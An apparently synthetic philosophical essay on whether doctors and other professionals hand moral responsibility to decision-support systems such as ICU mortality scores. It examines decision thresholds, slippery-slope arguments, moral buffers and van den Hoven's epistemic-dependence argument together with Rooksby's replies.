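# Decision-support systems as a moral crutch: whether professionals hand their responsibility to machines

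## What decision-support systems do, and what it means to be responsible for a decision

Intensive-care doctors sometimes have to decide whether to stop treating a patient who will probably die, and many have a computed estimate of that probability when they do. One common score, SAPS II, adds up points for twelve physiological measurements, the patient's age, the type of admission and three serious earlier illnesses. Like the older American score APACHE, it converts the total into a percentage chance of death. Even if the figure is 92%, the doctor still has to make the decision, sign the order and explain it to the family.

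Critics worry that a number like this can become a moral crutch, meaning a decision aid that its user relies on to avoid making a moral judgement, taking responsibility for it or justifying it. Others reply that the irresponsible professional is the one who ignores good advice. People disagree in the same way about software that advises judges, social workers, insurance reviewers and military officers.

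In *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care*, Liberski, Czajka and colleagues (2026) reviewed the hospital scores in routine European use and concluded that none was designed to settle whether an individual patient should go on receiving intensive care. The mortality scores exist mainly to compare groups of patients. Even when a predicted 90% risk of death is accurate, about one in ten such patients survives, and the score cannot identify which one. The reviewers recommend that doctors use a score to start a conversation, and they note that after fifty years of such scores, no current intensive-care guideline uses one to trigger a specific action.

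### Between a reference book and an autopilot

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction, ranking or recommendation while the person keeps the formal power to decide. This excludes medical textbooks, which contain the same text for every patient and leave the reader to apply it, and autopilots, which act on their own. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes a range from displays of relevant data to full automation that leaves the operator out of the decision. Most of the moral argument concerns systems in the middle of that range, where a person can still reject the recommendation.

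Regulators have had to apply this distinction. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, describes software that may inform or influence a clinician without being meant to "replace or direct" the clinician's judgement. Its examples range from reference information about a disease to ranked lists of treatments and a single named antibiotic for the doctor to consider. Two of its examples are close to the intensive-care case. The agency does not plan to enforce its device rules against a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning beforehand. It does intend to oversee a program that predicts in-hospital death from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care, partly because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to be able to review the basis for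 the output. For the FDA, then, a clinician's sign-off is not enough unless the clinician has the information and time to disagree.

### From a prediction to a recommendation

A prediction is the system's estimate of how likely an outcome is, such as death or rearrest. A recommendation is the system's advice on what to do, which adds a value judgement to a prediction. Hospitals can test a prediction such as "a 92% chance of death" by checking whether about 92 of every 100 patients given that figure die. Counting deaths cannot show that a recommendation such as "withdraw treatment" was right.

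The prediction is hard to check because doctors' decisions affect the outcomes used to check it. If doctors withdraw life support from patients with bad scores, those patients die, and their deaths appear to confirm the scores. Liberski and colleagues report that withdrawal accounts for up to 80% of deaths after cardiac arrest, so the problem is large there.

Clinicians often want a decision-support system to recommend an action. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for time-critical medicine, found that some participants struggled to interpret a risk level on its own. One clinician responded to "medium risk" by asking, "is it recommended, or is it not?" These participants also wanted to be free to ignore advice they thought was wrong. To make a recommendation, a system needs a rule for turning a probability into an action, usually a threshold.

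The threshold comes from comparing two mistakes. Let p be the patient's probability of dying even with full treatment, and let "acting" mean withdrawing treatment. Call the cost of acting wrongly C1: the doctor stops, and the patient would have lived. Call the cost of wrongly not acting C2: the doctor continues, and the patient dies anyway after more days of invasive care. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, since it is a mistake only if the patient would have survived. Continuing has an expected cost of p × C2. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

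p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

Nothing in the patient's blood tests supplies C1 or C2. Somebody has to judge how much worse it is to end a life that would have continued than to prolong a death, and that is a moral judgement whether a doctor makes it at the bedside or a programmer makes it in an office. Here is the patient at 0.92 under two such judgements, with C2 set to 1:

| Wrongly stopping, compared with wrongly continuing | Threshold | Expected cost of stopping | Expected cost of continuing | Advice |
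|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times as bad | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.92 | Stop |
| 19 times as bad | 0.95 | 1.52 | 0.92 | Continue |

The prediction is the same in both rows. The advice changes at the point where wrongly stopping is considered 11.5 times as bad as wrongly continuing, and a doctor who sees only the word "stop" on a screen cannot tell whether the designers chose a ratio above or below 11.5.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived this formula for medicine in 1975, for deciding whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of ordering a test first, which produces two thresholds, with testing in the range between them. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write the original formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the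 disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This is the same formula with H for C1 and B for C2. They object that the original left out how the person deciding weighs benefit against harm, and they add a term for it. In their version, a patient who minds the treatment's harms twice as much needs twice the probability of disease before accepting treatment.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), for example, uses the rule to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the ordinary sequence of offers or leave it. A setting called β represents how bad it is to wrongly take a kidney out of sequence, relative to wrongly keeping it in. The threshold for keeping it in is 1/(1 + β). The paper tries values of β from 0.1 to 9, which lowers the threshold from about 0.91 to 0.10. Its main results use 0.5, for a threshold of two-thirds. This is a decent approach because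 readers can see the value judgement and argue with it.

Many systems are less open. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) surveys how people pick thresholds and finds that they have mostly not built on Pauker and Kassirer. A common default is to call anything at or above 0.5 positive, which the paper describes as a convention without a clear principle. A threshold of 0.5 treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Hardly anyone believes that about withdrawing life support, where wrongly withdrawing it is the worse mistake, or about screening for a treatable cancer, where missing a case is worse. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) gives an example that reverses the 0.90 case, in which a threshold of 0.1 makes it nine times as important to classify people with the disease correctly as people without it.

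Steinberg, Callaway and colleagues (2019), in *Prognostication after cardiac arrest*, surveyed 640 clinicians about the errors they would tolerate. Of these, 56% would accept a false positive rate of at most 0.1% for withdrawing life support from someone who might have recovered, and 59% would accept an error rate of at most 1% for continuing it in someone beyond recovery. Palliative-care staff tolerated more error in withdrawal than other clinicians did, and clinicians with under five years' experience tolerated less error of either kind than those with over ten.

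*Prognostication survey*, which appears to be the questionnaire behind the survey, describes the first error as the chance that a comatose patient whose test predicts no awakening could have woken and functioned well. Taken literally, a limit of 0.1% on that chance means withdrawing treatment only when the probability that the prediction is right exceeds 0.999, which makes wrongful withdrawal 999 times as bad as wrongful continuation. Ratios of 9 and 19 make the arithmetic easy, but most of these clinicians would probably find both reckless. Steinberg and colleagues add that current tests may not be able to meet the standards their respondents set.

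Practice looks looser than the survey answers. For *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), 38 experts reviewed 1,431 patients who had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. Its abstract reports that 913 of them (63.8%) had some chance of recovery, but this counts every patient whom at least one expert gave a chance of 1% or better. The experts all agreed on such a chance in only 227 of these cases and disagreed in the other 686. That much disagreement among specialists looking at the same records is a reason to doubt that unaided judgement is stable.

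Doctors' values vary too. *Burying our mistakes*, a 2020 ethics paper on severe brain injury, reports that doctors' own beliefs and practice style strongly influence their recommendations to withhold or withdraw treatment. A hospital that set and published one threshold for these recommendations would remove some of that variation, but it would also make one committee's moral judgement the default for every patient. A doctor could then follow the advice without noticing that anyone had made a moral judgement.

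Better prediction helps only partly. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, a 2026 review, reports that machine-learning models can improve on the traditional mortality scores. More accurate models should move more patients' predicted probabilities towards 0 or 1, leaving fewer patients in the range where the choice of threshold matters, but they do not change the threshold. The formula also omits things a doctor would want to consider, such as what the patient asked for. In its simple form, it also leaves out the option that Liberski and colleagues favour in uncertain cases, which is an agreed period of full treatment followed by a review.

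### Being responsible

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) sets out three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must have helped cause the outcome and had some control over it. They must have known, or been in a position to know, what their action might lead to. And they must have been free to act otherwise.

A doctor who signs a withdrawal order plainly contributes to what follows, but so do other people. The encyclopedia's standard case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, contributing to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person. The entry adds that this does not make everyone innocent, since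 many people involved could have acted differently.

The knowledge condition is also hard to apply in this case. One Therac-25 operator had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had no bearing on patient safety, so she missed the sign of an overdose. Whether she should have known depends on what the manufacturer had told her and on how much we can reasonably expect of someone who sees false alarms all day. A doctor using an opaque score is in a similar position, though usually with more time and training.

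For the user of a decision-support system, freedom to act otherwise means being able to override the system, that is, to depart from its recommendation. A doctor who has formal permission to override may have little freedom to do so if every override brings an hour of paperwork or a reprimand.

A person is morally responsible in this sense if praise or blame would be fitting. People also use the word "responsibility" for the duties of a role, for legal liability and for a feeling, and a person can have one of these four without the others. Suppose a laboratory fault has corrupted the 92% and the true figure is 60%. The doctor withdraws treatment and the patient dies. Looking after this patient was the doctor's job, so the doctor has role responsibility whatever happened in the laboratory. Whether the doctor deserves blame depends on the three conditions, and above all on whether there were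 signs of the fault at the bedside. A court might hold the hospital or the laboratory liable, but not the doctor. Clinicians in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation that stays in the patient's record.

Felt responsibility is how responsible the doctor takes themselves to be, and it may not match any of the other three. Some doctors would feel deeply responsible for an error they had no chance of catching, while others might feel very little about one they should have caught. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that acting through technology from far away can weaken the feeling, since the person may never meet those affected or see what happened to them. They may still be just as blameworthy as if they had acted in person.

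Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. It can cause errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice. The FDA distinguishes these from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared.

### What "moral crutch" can mean

People who call a decision-support system a moral crutch may be making any of four claims, and the evidence for each is different.

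The mildest claim is that users feel less responsible. Cummings quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who warned in 1983 that users "may feel that the machine is in complete control". Researchers can test this fairly directly by giving some people machine advice and others none, then asking both groups how responsible they feel. But such tests rely on self-reports, often after decisions with little at stake.

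A critic may instead mean that users *are* less responsible. A questionnaire can't establish that, because a doctor who feels very guilty might still have a good excuse. Whether users are less responsible depends on the three conditions, so the relevant facts are what the user could find out about the system, how long they had and what would have happened to them if they had refused. The critic also has to argue for how much knowledge or freedom is enough.

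Or the charge may be that people use the machine as an excuse. Sheridan's sentence goes on to describe users disclaiming personal accountability for errors, which people do in front of an audience, such as a patient's family, a manager or a court. The evidence for this is in case notes and testimony, and in whether the audience accepts the excuse. Someone who feels wholly responsible can still offer the excuse in bad faith, and an inquiry may accept it even when it is false.

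The last claim is that people may lose the ability to make moral decisions through lack of practice, which is usually called moral deskilling. Santa Clara University's *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling* raises the prospect that AI will in many cases replace people's own capacity for such decisions. A user could lose this ability while feeling responsible, being responsible and never making excuses. To detect the loss, a researcher would have to follow the same professionals for years and then test how well they judge with the system switched off.

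## The argument that reliance on machine advice erodes responsibility step by step

Critics worry about what several years of using machine-generated scores will do to a hospital, even if each change along the way looks sensible to the people who make it. Few of them think that a doctor gives up responsibility the first time a score appears on a screen.

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn made this argument in *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (1992), which Weckert (2007) includes in the anthology *Computer Ethics*. They start from the view that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can be morally responsible. If a boulder kills a hiker, we blame a person who pushed it in order to kill, but nobody blames the ground if it shifted and sent the boulder down. Friedman and Kahn think computers, like the ground, lack beliefs, desires and intentions, so a computer cannot take over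 any responsibility that a doctor gives up.

Friedman and Kahn think bad design can hide users' responsibility from them. It can reduce people to mechanical roles in which they no longer see themselves as deciding anything, or it can make the computer look like an agent with purposes of its own. To illustrate both, they imagine the intensive-care score APACHE connected to life-support machines and able to switch them off. The family would see a computer that had decided to end a life, and the doctors could distance themselves from the decision. Hardly anyone would build such a system, but Friedman and Kahn argue that a hospital could end up in nearly the same position while using the score only for advice.

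### What APACHE computes

APACHE stands for Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation. Staff calculate the best-known version, APACHE II, on the day an adult enters intensive care (Fischer, Brothers and colleagues, 2016, *Clinical decision-making and secondary findings in systems medicine*). Scores run from 0 to 71, with higher scores for sicker patients. Most of the points come from routine measurements such as temperature, heart rate and creatinine, which reflects kidney function.

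The total is not itself a probability. William Knaus and colleagues, who published APACHE II in 1985, gave a formula for converting it into a risk of death R:

ln(R / (1 − R)) = −3.517 + 0.146 × score + 0.603 (after emergency surgery only) + a weight for the diagnosis.

The last term can matter more than the score. The weight is 0.393 for a patient admitted after a cardiac arrest and −3.353 for one admitted after a drug overdose, so if both have a score of 25, their predicted risks are about 63% and 4%.

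Like other mortality scores, APACHE II is not really meant to predict whether a particular patient will survive, and its formula contains no rule for stopping treatment. Fischer and colleagues call it highly questionable to stop treatment based on such a score.

Friedman and Kahn nevertheless describe APACHE as a model that determines when to withdraw life support, and say that no hospital was yet using it clinically. They seem to have treated two programs as one. To show that APACHE's developers wanted it only for consultation, they quote a warning that predictions "should never dictate clinical decisions". The warning comes from a 1989 paper whose first author, René Chang, helped develop a different program that did predict the deaths of individual patients. That program's later history is a better test of Friedman and Kahn's argument than APACHE's.

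### How advice could become a decision

Friedman and Kahn imagine a hospital that uses APACHE purely as a consultant. It performs well, so the staff trust it more, and its recommendations gain authority among doctors generally. Staff begin to act on them more or less automatically. Eventually the prediction determines the orders that doctors still sign, because even an experienced doctor finds it hard to object when that means disagreeing with the medical community.

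In Cummings's version, tired and overworked medical staff rely on the APACHE score for their hardest decisions. Its output becomes a rule of thumb and then the default, until someone can say that the computer, not the doctor, decided to turn off life support. Cummings invented that remark to illustrate the danger. She also assumes that APACHE has "consistently made accurate recommendations", although she has just described it as predictive for groups and not for individuals.

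Fear of lawsuits could also increase reliance on machine advice. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*, an article on machine ethics, cites Friedman and Kahn and suggests that doctors may be uneasy about ignoring a machine's advice when lawyers can retrieve a computerised record of it. It also predicts that people will come to rely on such systems as decision-makers in all but name, but offers no observations of this happening.

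In InformationWeek's *Can Critical Care Analytics Overcome Ethics Concerns?*, a former employee of APACHE Medical Systems recalls that in the 1990s the company's software gave healthcare providers and payers predictions of mortality, length of stay and the resources needed to keep a patient alive. A payer with those figures has a reason to ask why an expensive patient with a poor score is still in intensive care.

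### The moral buffer

The user in these stories has what Cummings calls a moral buffer, an interface or recommendation that lets people distance themselves from the harm they decide on. She developed the idea mainly for weapons and opens with the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns.

Cummings distinguishes a moral buffer from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people suppress their conscience so that they can do something they would normally condemn. Disengagement happens in a person's thinking, whereas a buffer is an object or a procedure, so a designer can create one by accident and it can influence a well-meaning user who doesn't notice it. Cummings adds that people can disengage by means of a buffer. The two concepts overlap somewhat, because she counts the military euphemism "distant punishment" as buffering, and euphemism is one of Bandura's mechanisms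 of disengagement. The distinction is still useful because a hospital can redesign a screen more easily than it can change how its doctors reason morally.

One of her examples is a program for planning missile strikes that had a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature. She thinks the dog could make it easier to feel detached while planning someone's death. That is plausible, but she has no evidence that the dog affected any planner.

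Physical distance is the part of the idea with the most evidence, some of which Cummings takes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person, the "learner", increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Cummings reports that 70% of volunteers refused when they could see the learner, while 35% refused when the learner was "completely out of contact".

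Milgram's conditions do not quite match that description. Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, a textbook table, has the obedience rates for most of them, and Miller (2014), a blog post on the experiments, has the refusal rate for the condition in which the volunteer had to touch the learner:

| Contact with the learner | Went to the maximum shock | Refused at some point |
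|---|---|---|
| Separate rooms, no sound (pilot study) | 100% | 0% |
| Separate rooms, learner pounds on the wall | 65% | 35% |
| Separate rooms, learner's voice audible | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Same room | 40% | 60% |
| Same room, volunteer must touch the learner | 30% | 70% |

Cummings's 70% is therefore the refusal rate among volunteers who had to physically force the learner to take the shock. When the learner was only in the same room, 60% refused. Her 35% comes from a condition in which volunteers couldn't see the learner but could still hear him. *Obedience to Authority* describes him pounding on the wall after the 300-volt shock. In the pilot study, where the learner made no sound, everyone went to the maximum. Cummings therefore overstates the effect of seeing the victim and understates the effect of complete separation, but her general point about distance still holds.

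The point applies less clearly to intensive care. A missile planner may be a thousand miles from the target, but a doctor who withdraws treatment is often beside the patient, and a score on a screen doesn't change that. In medicine, the buffer would have to come mostly from the other things Cummings describes, which are treating the machine as a legitimate authority and as an agent.

An authority figure in the room told Milgram's volunteers that they had to continue. Milgram thought that obedient people enter what he called an agentic state, in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching text, recounts this theory and reports that obedience averaged about 43% across all the conditions but varied widely between them. A mortality score cannot give orders or object when a doctor ignores it. It could acquire that kind of authority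 only if colleagues and managers backed it, as they do in Friedman and Kahn's account.

Some evidence also suggests that people do not readily accept machines as moral authorities. *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* reports nine studies in which people disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the decisions turned out well. This was partly because they thought machines cannot fully think or feel. But one way the researchers tried to make machines more acceptable was to limit them to giving advice. If that works, people may be least wary of advisory systems, the kind that Friedman and Kahn worried about.

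As evidence that people treat machines as agents, Cummings cites airline pilots who ask of their flight computers, "Why did it do that?" People also talk this way about ordinary devices such as printers, so the question is weak evidence that they think a machine can take the blame. She also cites interviews with 29 male computer-science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. This is more direct evidence, though the students were not professionals explaining their own decisions.

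*Decision-making technologies* (Wallace, 2013), a philosophy thesis on health care and child protection, describes a kind of buffering that does not depend on distance. A child-protection worker may visit a family at home and still see them through an assessment form. The form can narrow the worker's attention, replace a changing family with a fixed description, and present a moral judgement as a technical one. A hidden threshold for withdrawing treatment has the same effect on a doctor.

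### The argument as numbered premises

With these mechanisms added, the argument runs as follows. The label after each premise marks the kind of claim it makes.

1. The system's advice is good often enough that staff come to trust it. (Psychological)
2. Busy staff who trust the advice stop checking it against the patient in front of them. (Psychological)
3. The hospital makes following the advice the normal course, so that only an override needs a justification. (Institutional)
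4. Staff who disagree with the advice usually keep quiet, because an override costs them time and exposes them to criticism. (Institutional)
5. Staff come to regard the result as the computer's decision and stop asking whether it is right. (Psychological)
6. A computer cannot be responsible for a decision, and somebody ought to take responsibility for a decision to let a patient die. (Moral)

If all six claims are true, a hospital that adopts the system only for advice will end up letting patients die as a result of decisions that nobody takes responsibility for.

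The conclusion is more limited than it may seem. Friedman and Kahn themselves hold that a doctor who regards the result as the computer's decision is mistaken, and is just as responsible as before. The fourth premise could show a real loss of responsibility, but only if an override were so burdensome that the doctor was no longer free to refuse. An hour of paperwork probably isn't that burdensome when the alternative is to withdraw treatment from someone who might live.

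The sixth premise also has opponents. The philosopher John Snapper argues for treating the computer as an agent that can be responsible for certain kinds of error, to spread responsibility more widely and make clinicians more willing to use helpful machines. If he is right, some of what critics call erosion is a sensible redistribution of responsibility. But it is hard to see what this adds for a bereaved family. They cannot question the computer or expect it to make amends, so some person or company still has to answer for it.

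### Why a hospital might not be able to stop halfway

This is a slippery-slope argument, and such arguments have a poor reputation because people often just assert that one thing will lead to another. A sound one needs a mechanism for each step and a reason why people who dislike where they are heading won't stop.

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, catalogued such mechanisms in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He asks how a decision someone supports can raise the chance of a later one they oppose. The first decision can make the second cheaper. After a hospital has paid for the software and trained everyone to use it, following its advice adds almost no expense, while a separate assessment still takes a doctor's time. The first decision can also change attitudes, since people tend to assume that an established practice is reasonable. A junior doctor who has only seen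 colleagues follow the software's advice may assume that good doctors do so.

Volokh also explains how a compromise can be unstable. A hospital manager might have three options: use no score, require doctors to check the score against their own full assessment, or let doctors normally just follow it. The second option, the compromise, is the most expensive because the hospital pays for both the software and the doctors' time. The manager may agree to it as a trial and then find that either of the other options looks better. Returning to no score would mean writing off the software, so the manager lets doctors normally follow the score.

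The philosopher Douglas Walton adds, in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (2015), that slippery slope arguments usually involve a grey zone, and that people lose control of where they are going somewhere within it. Reliance on machine advice fits this description well, because a doctor who considers the system's score and agrees with it signs the same form as a doctor who has stopped thinking about it. Nothing signals the change from the first doctor to the second, and a manager who reads the files would see no difference.

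Even with a mechanism for every step, the whole slide may be unlikely. Suppose each of the first five premises has a 0.8 chance of holding at a given hospital. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Someone who finds every step plausible should then still bet against the conclusion. (The sixth premise is left out because it is a moral claim and does not describe something that may or may not happen at the hospital.)

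But the steps are probably not independent. A hospital that has built the score into its records and training is more likely to make it the default, and once it is the default, doctors who disagree are more likely to keep quiet. If trust has a 0.8 chance of developing, and each of the four later steps has a 0.95 chance once the one before it has happened, the chance of all five is 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or about 0.65. All of these numbers are invented, but they show how much the result depends on entrenchment, meaning how far each step makes the next one easier and a return harder. None of the critics discussed here has measured entrenchment. Even a 0.33 chance would justify some precautions if the outcome is bad enough.

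None of the critics thinks the slide is inevitable. Friedman and Kahn recommend involving future users in the design, and mention a project in which hospital nurses helped define what a record-keeping system was for. They hope that people who have shaped a system will see themselves as responsible for how it works. Cummings draws on research showing that people make less effort in groups, and suggests involving fewer people in each decision. Wallace recommends nearly the opposite, that practitioners deliberate together to make up for one another's weaknesses. In intensive care, Wallace's advice is closer to existing practice.

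### What happened in intensive care

The APACHE story was a conjecture. Friedman and Kahn introduced it with the words "Let us imagine", and neither they nor Cummings described a hospital where it had happened.

The nearest real case is Chang's Riyadh Intensive Care Program, which hospitals in Germany introduced in the 1990s. According to Fischer and colleagues, it combined a prognosis with a measure of how much treatment and nursing a patient was receiving. The result was meant to show when the cost of treatment was out of proportion to the chance of survival. Its predictions were supposedly 99.9% accurate. Critics called it the "death computer", and doctors, ethicists and politicians argued fiercely about it.

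Chang did not want the program to decide. If it predicted death, doctors were to check the data for errors and try any remaining treatment that might make a substantial difference. They were to begin discussing withdrawing treatment with the relatives and staff only if that failed. These precautions are sensible, although a computer's prediction still starts the process.

The program failed because its predictions were wrong. Its developers had found no false predictions of death, but other investigators found that up to 41% of the patients it predicted would die survived. In one study, a third of 53 patients with a "high probability of death" lived. Critics of the slippery-slope argument can fairly point out that outside testing stopped the erosion of responsibility early. But the investigators could count those survivors only because doctors had kept treating them. A hospital that closely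 follows its machine's predictions loses the evidence that would show they were wrong, and this may be the best reason to think that a late correction would fail.

Doctors elsewhere do not seem to have handed the decision to a score. *Causes of death and determinants of outcome in critically ill patients* (2006) describes a practice in which at least two senior intensive-care doctors had to agree with the patient or next of kin before anyone limited life support. They considered predicted survival, along with the patient's wishes and likely quality of life. In *Agreement between Family Members and the Physician's View in the ICU Environment* (2023), 46 of 162 patients met the doctors' criteria for withdrawal, mostly because the doctors expected a poor quality of life or thought treatment was futile. Those 46 also had higher APACHE scores, averaging 21.5 against 15.9 for the others.

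Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Current Situation and Associated Factors of Withdrawing or Withholding Life Support*, found the same association among 322 patients at a Chinese cancer centre, and *End-of-life decisions in Greek intensive care units* (2010) found it among 306 patients who died. The association does not show that the scores drove the decisions, because APACHE measures how ill people are, and doctors limit treatment for very ill people whether or not they have looked at a score.

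The decision also usually differs from the single switch in the thought experiment. The Greek doctors limited treatment in 182 of those 306 cases, mostly by not attempting resuscitation, and withdrew it in only nine. *Withholding or withdrawal of treatment under French rules* (2015) followed 777 patients whose treatment doctors had limited in some way, and 133 of them (17%) left hospital alive.

A large American trial called SUPPORT, published in 1995, came closer to testing how a computed prognosis affects doctors. Its second phase covered 4,804 seriously ill patients at five teaching hospitals. Some of their doctors received computed survival estimates and help from a specially trained nurse, while the others received neither. The estimates made no difference to when doctors wrote do-not-resuscitate orders or to how long patients spent in intensive care before they died. If anything, these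 doctors were too slow to act on the estimates. But they had a decent reason to set them aside, because the estimates were fairly rough for any one patient. Doctors would not have that reason with a program as accurate as Chang's was supposed to be.

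## The argument that a user who cannot check the machine is not fully responsible

A doctor who cannot check a very accurate system is in a harder position than the doctors in the SUPPORT trial. In 1998 the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven argued that people in this position are not morally responsible when the system is wrong and their decision ends in disaster. His claim is about what users are answerable for, so it does not depend on how guilty they feel.

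### Van den Hoven's argument

Emma Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, sets out the argument step by step before criticising it. It starts from the philosopher John Hardwig's idea of epistemic dependence, which means having good reason to believe a source whose claims one cannot check. Hardwig's example was his own belief in Einstein's theory of relativity, which he accepted because physicists had good reason to accept it. Someone using a decision-support system can depend on it in the same way. If she cannot evaluate its output but has good reason to think the system can get the answer right, it would be irrational for her to prefer her own guess.

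Hardwig had plenty of time to read more physics. Van den Hoven is interested in people who work in what he calls an artificial epistemic niche, which meets four conditions:

1. Nobody can inspect or keep track of everything the system is doing.
2. The user has to decide, has very little time, and cannot get expert help from outside.
3. The system may contain errors, such as programming bugs, a faulty model of the world, or faults that appear only when several systems are connected.
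4. As a result, the user cannot question the system as people question a human expert to find out how reliable the expert is.

Van den Hoven calls a user "epistemically enslaved" if she depends on a system in Hardwig's sense and works in a niche of this kind. She accepts the system's claims without knowing the grounds for them, so she lacks intellectual autonomy. She therefore cannot decide for herself what to do or fully justify it to anyone else. Both abilities are part of being morally autonomous, so van den Hoven concludes that the user is not morally responsible for a disaster that the system's error leads her to cause. An undated abstract by van den Hoven, *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, describes such users as people whose "cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp". The computer lets them make decisions that they could neither make nor defend without it.

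Few users meet all four conditions. A doctor with an APACHE II score can look up the formula, usually has time to think, and can ask a senior colleague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes American judges who used risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding them, because the calculation method was proprietary. But a judge can usually adjourn and ask for expert evidence. A doctor responding to an alarm comes closer to meeting the conditions. Pozzi and van den Hoven (2023), in *Physicians' Professional Role in Clinical Care*, give the example of a system that predicts circulatory failure in intensive care so that staff can intervene quickly.

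### Rooksby's replies

Rooksby points out that depending on experts is ordinary. She says that she could be enslaved, by van den Hoven's definition, to her mechanic, the makers of her power tools and even her own glasses. She thinks this enslavement amounts to epistemic dependence plus time pressure. If that combination removed responsibility, people would be responsible for much less than we normally assume. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* (2026) makes a similar point about doctors, who rely on laboratories, imaging equipment and other people's research. It considers this reliance rational as long as the sources are reliable, although it means faked data can deceive doctors.

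This reply shows only that computers are not a special case, which leaves open whether their users are responsible. If a mechanic fits a car's brakes badly and they fail at a junction, we normally excuse the driver. Van den Hoven could accept that such excuses are common, but he would have more trouble defending his claim that enslaved users lose their status as autonomous moral persons. Nobody would say that about the driver, who had good reason to believe, wrongly, that her brakes worked.

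Rooksby also denies that the system forces its users to believe anything. Van den Hoven argues that people cannot choose their beliefs, and that training leads users to regard the system as accurate, so they have no choice but to believe it. Rooksby replies that she usually trusts her petrol gauge but is not compelled to. She borrows a distinction from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, for whom believing a claim means feeling that it is true, while accepting it means deciding to use it as a premise. Suppose an air traffic controller sees a plane heading for a runway that the system reports as clear. The controller may believe her eyes and still accept the report, because the system is generally far more reliable than she is. She could then defend herself by saying that deferring was rational, but not by saying that she had no choice.

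But deferring may not be rational in this case, even if the system is more reliable. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time and the controller's eyes 90% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and the runway was equally likely to be clear or occupied. When the system reports "clear" and her eyes disagree, the odds that it is clear are

(0.95 × 0.10) : (0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 2.1 : 1.

If a system reports that a runway is clear and is probably right, but there is about a one-in-three chance that the runway is occupied, an air traffic controller should keep other planes off it. A false alarm delays flights by a few minutes, while a collision could kill hundreds of people. The figures are invented, but the example shows that a user can trust a system about the facts and still have to decide what to do.

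Rooksby bases her best reply on this point, arguing that users usually keep some discretion over how to act. She takes a case from van den Hoven in which French police officers shot and killed a driver after a computer wrongly reported the car as stolen. Following the philosopher Ronald Milo, she holds that ignorance excuses an act only if the person could not reasonably have been expected to avoid the ignorance and, given that ignorance, could not have avoided the act. The officers may meet the first condition, since they had no way of checking the report. But the report did not require them to shoot. Assuming that they had less deadly options, they could have avoided killing the driver even while believing that the car was stolen, so they are answerable for the shooting. The computer's error does little to excuse them anyway, because the theft alone would not have justified killing the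 driver even if the report had been true.

### When the system recommends an action

The police case suits Rooksby's argument because the computer only gave the officers a fact, and they had to decide what to do about it. She accepts that a user who receives an order from a system may have no reasonable alternative to following it. A recommendation falls somewhere between a fact and an order.

If a screen shows only "stop treatment", a doctor who disagrees cannot tell whether she disputes the patient's chances or the hidden threshold. The system's estimate of the chances may well be better than hers, but it has no such advantage on the moral question of where to set the threshold. She still has the formal power to refuse, but less information for deciding whether she should. Rooksby's reply is therefore weaker here, though a designer could restore much of its force by displaying the probability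 and the threshold separately.

In van den Hoven's later work, which concentrates on recommendations, Pozzi and van den Hoven argue that doctors have a moral reason to follow the most advanced system available unless they have solid independent grounds not to. A doctor in an epistemic niche often cannot produce such grounds on the spot, so if she overrides the system, she takes a moral risk that she cannot justify at the time. In a talk at the European Parliament's library (*AI and Ethics*, 2023), van den Hoven said that the person is then "effectively reduced to a component of the system".

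In *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) use the term "harmful epistemic dependence" for cases where a clinician cannot critically assess an output when she has to use it, and is therefore morally obliged to comply. Rooksby's point about belief does not answer this version of the argument, because a doctor may privately disbelieve the output and still have no good defence for ignoring it.

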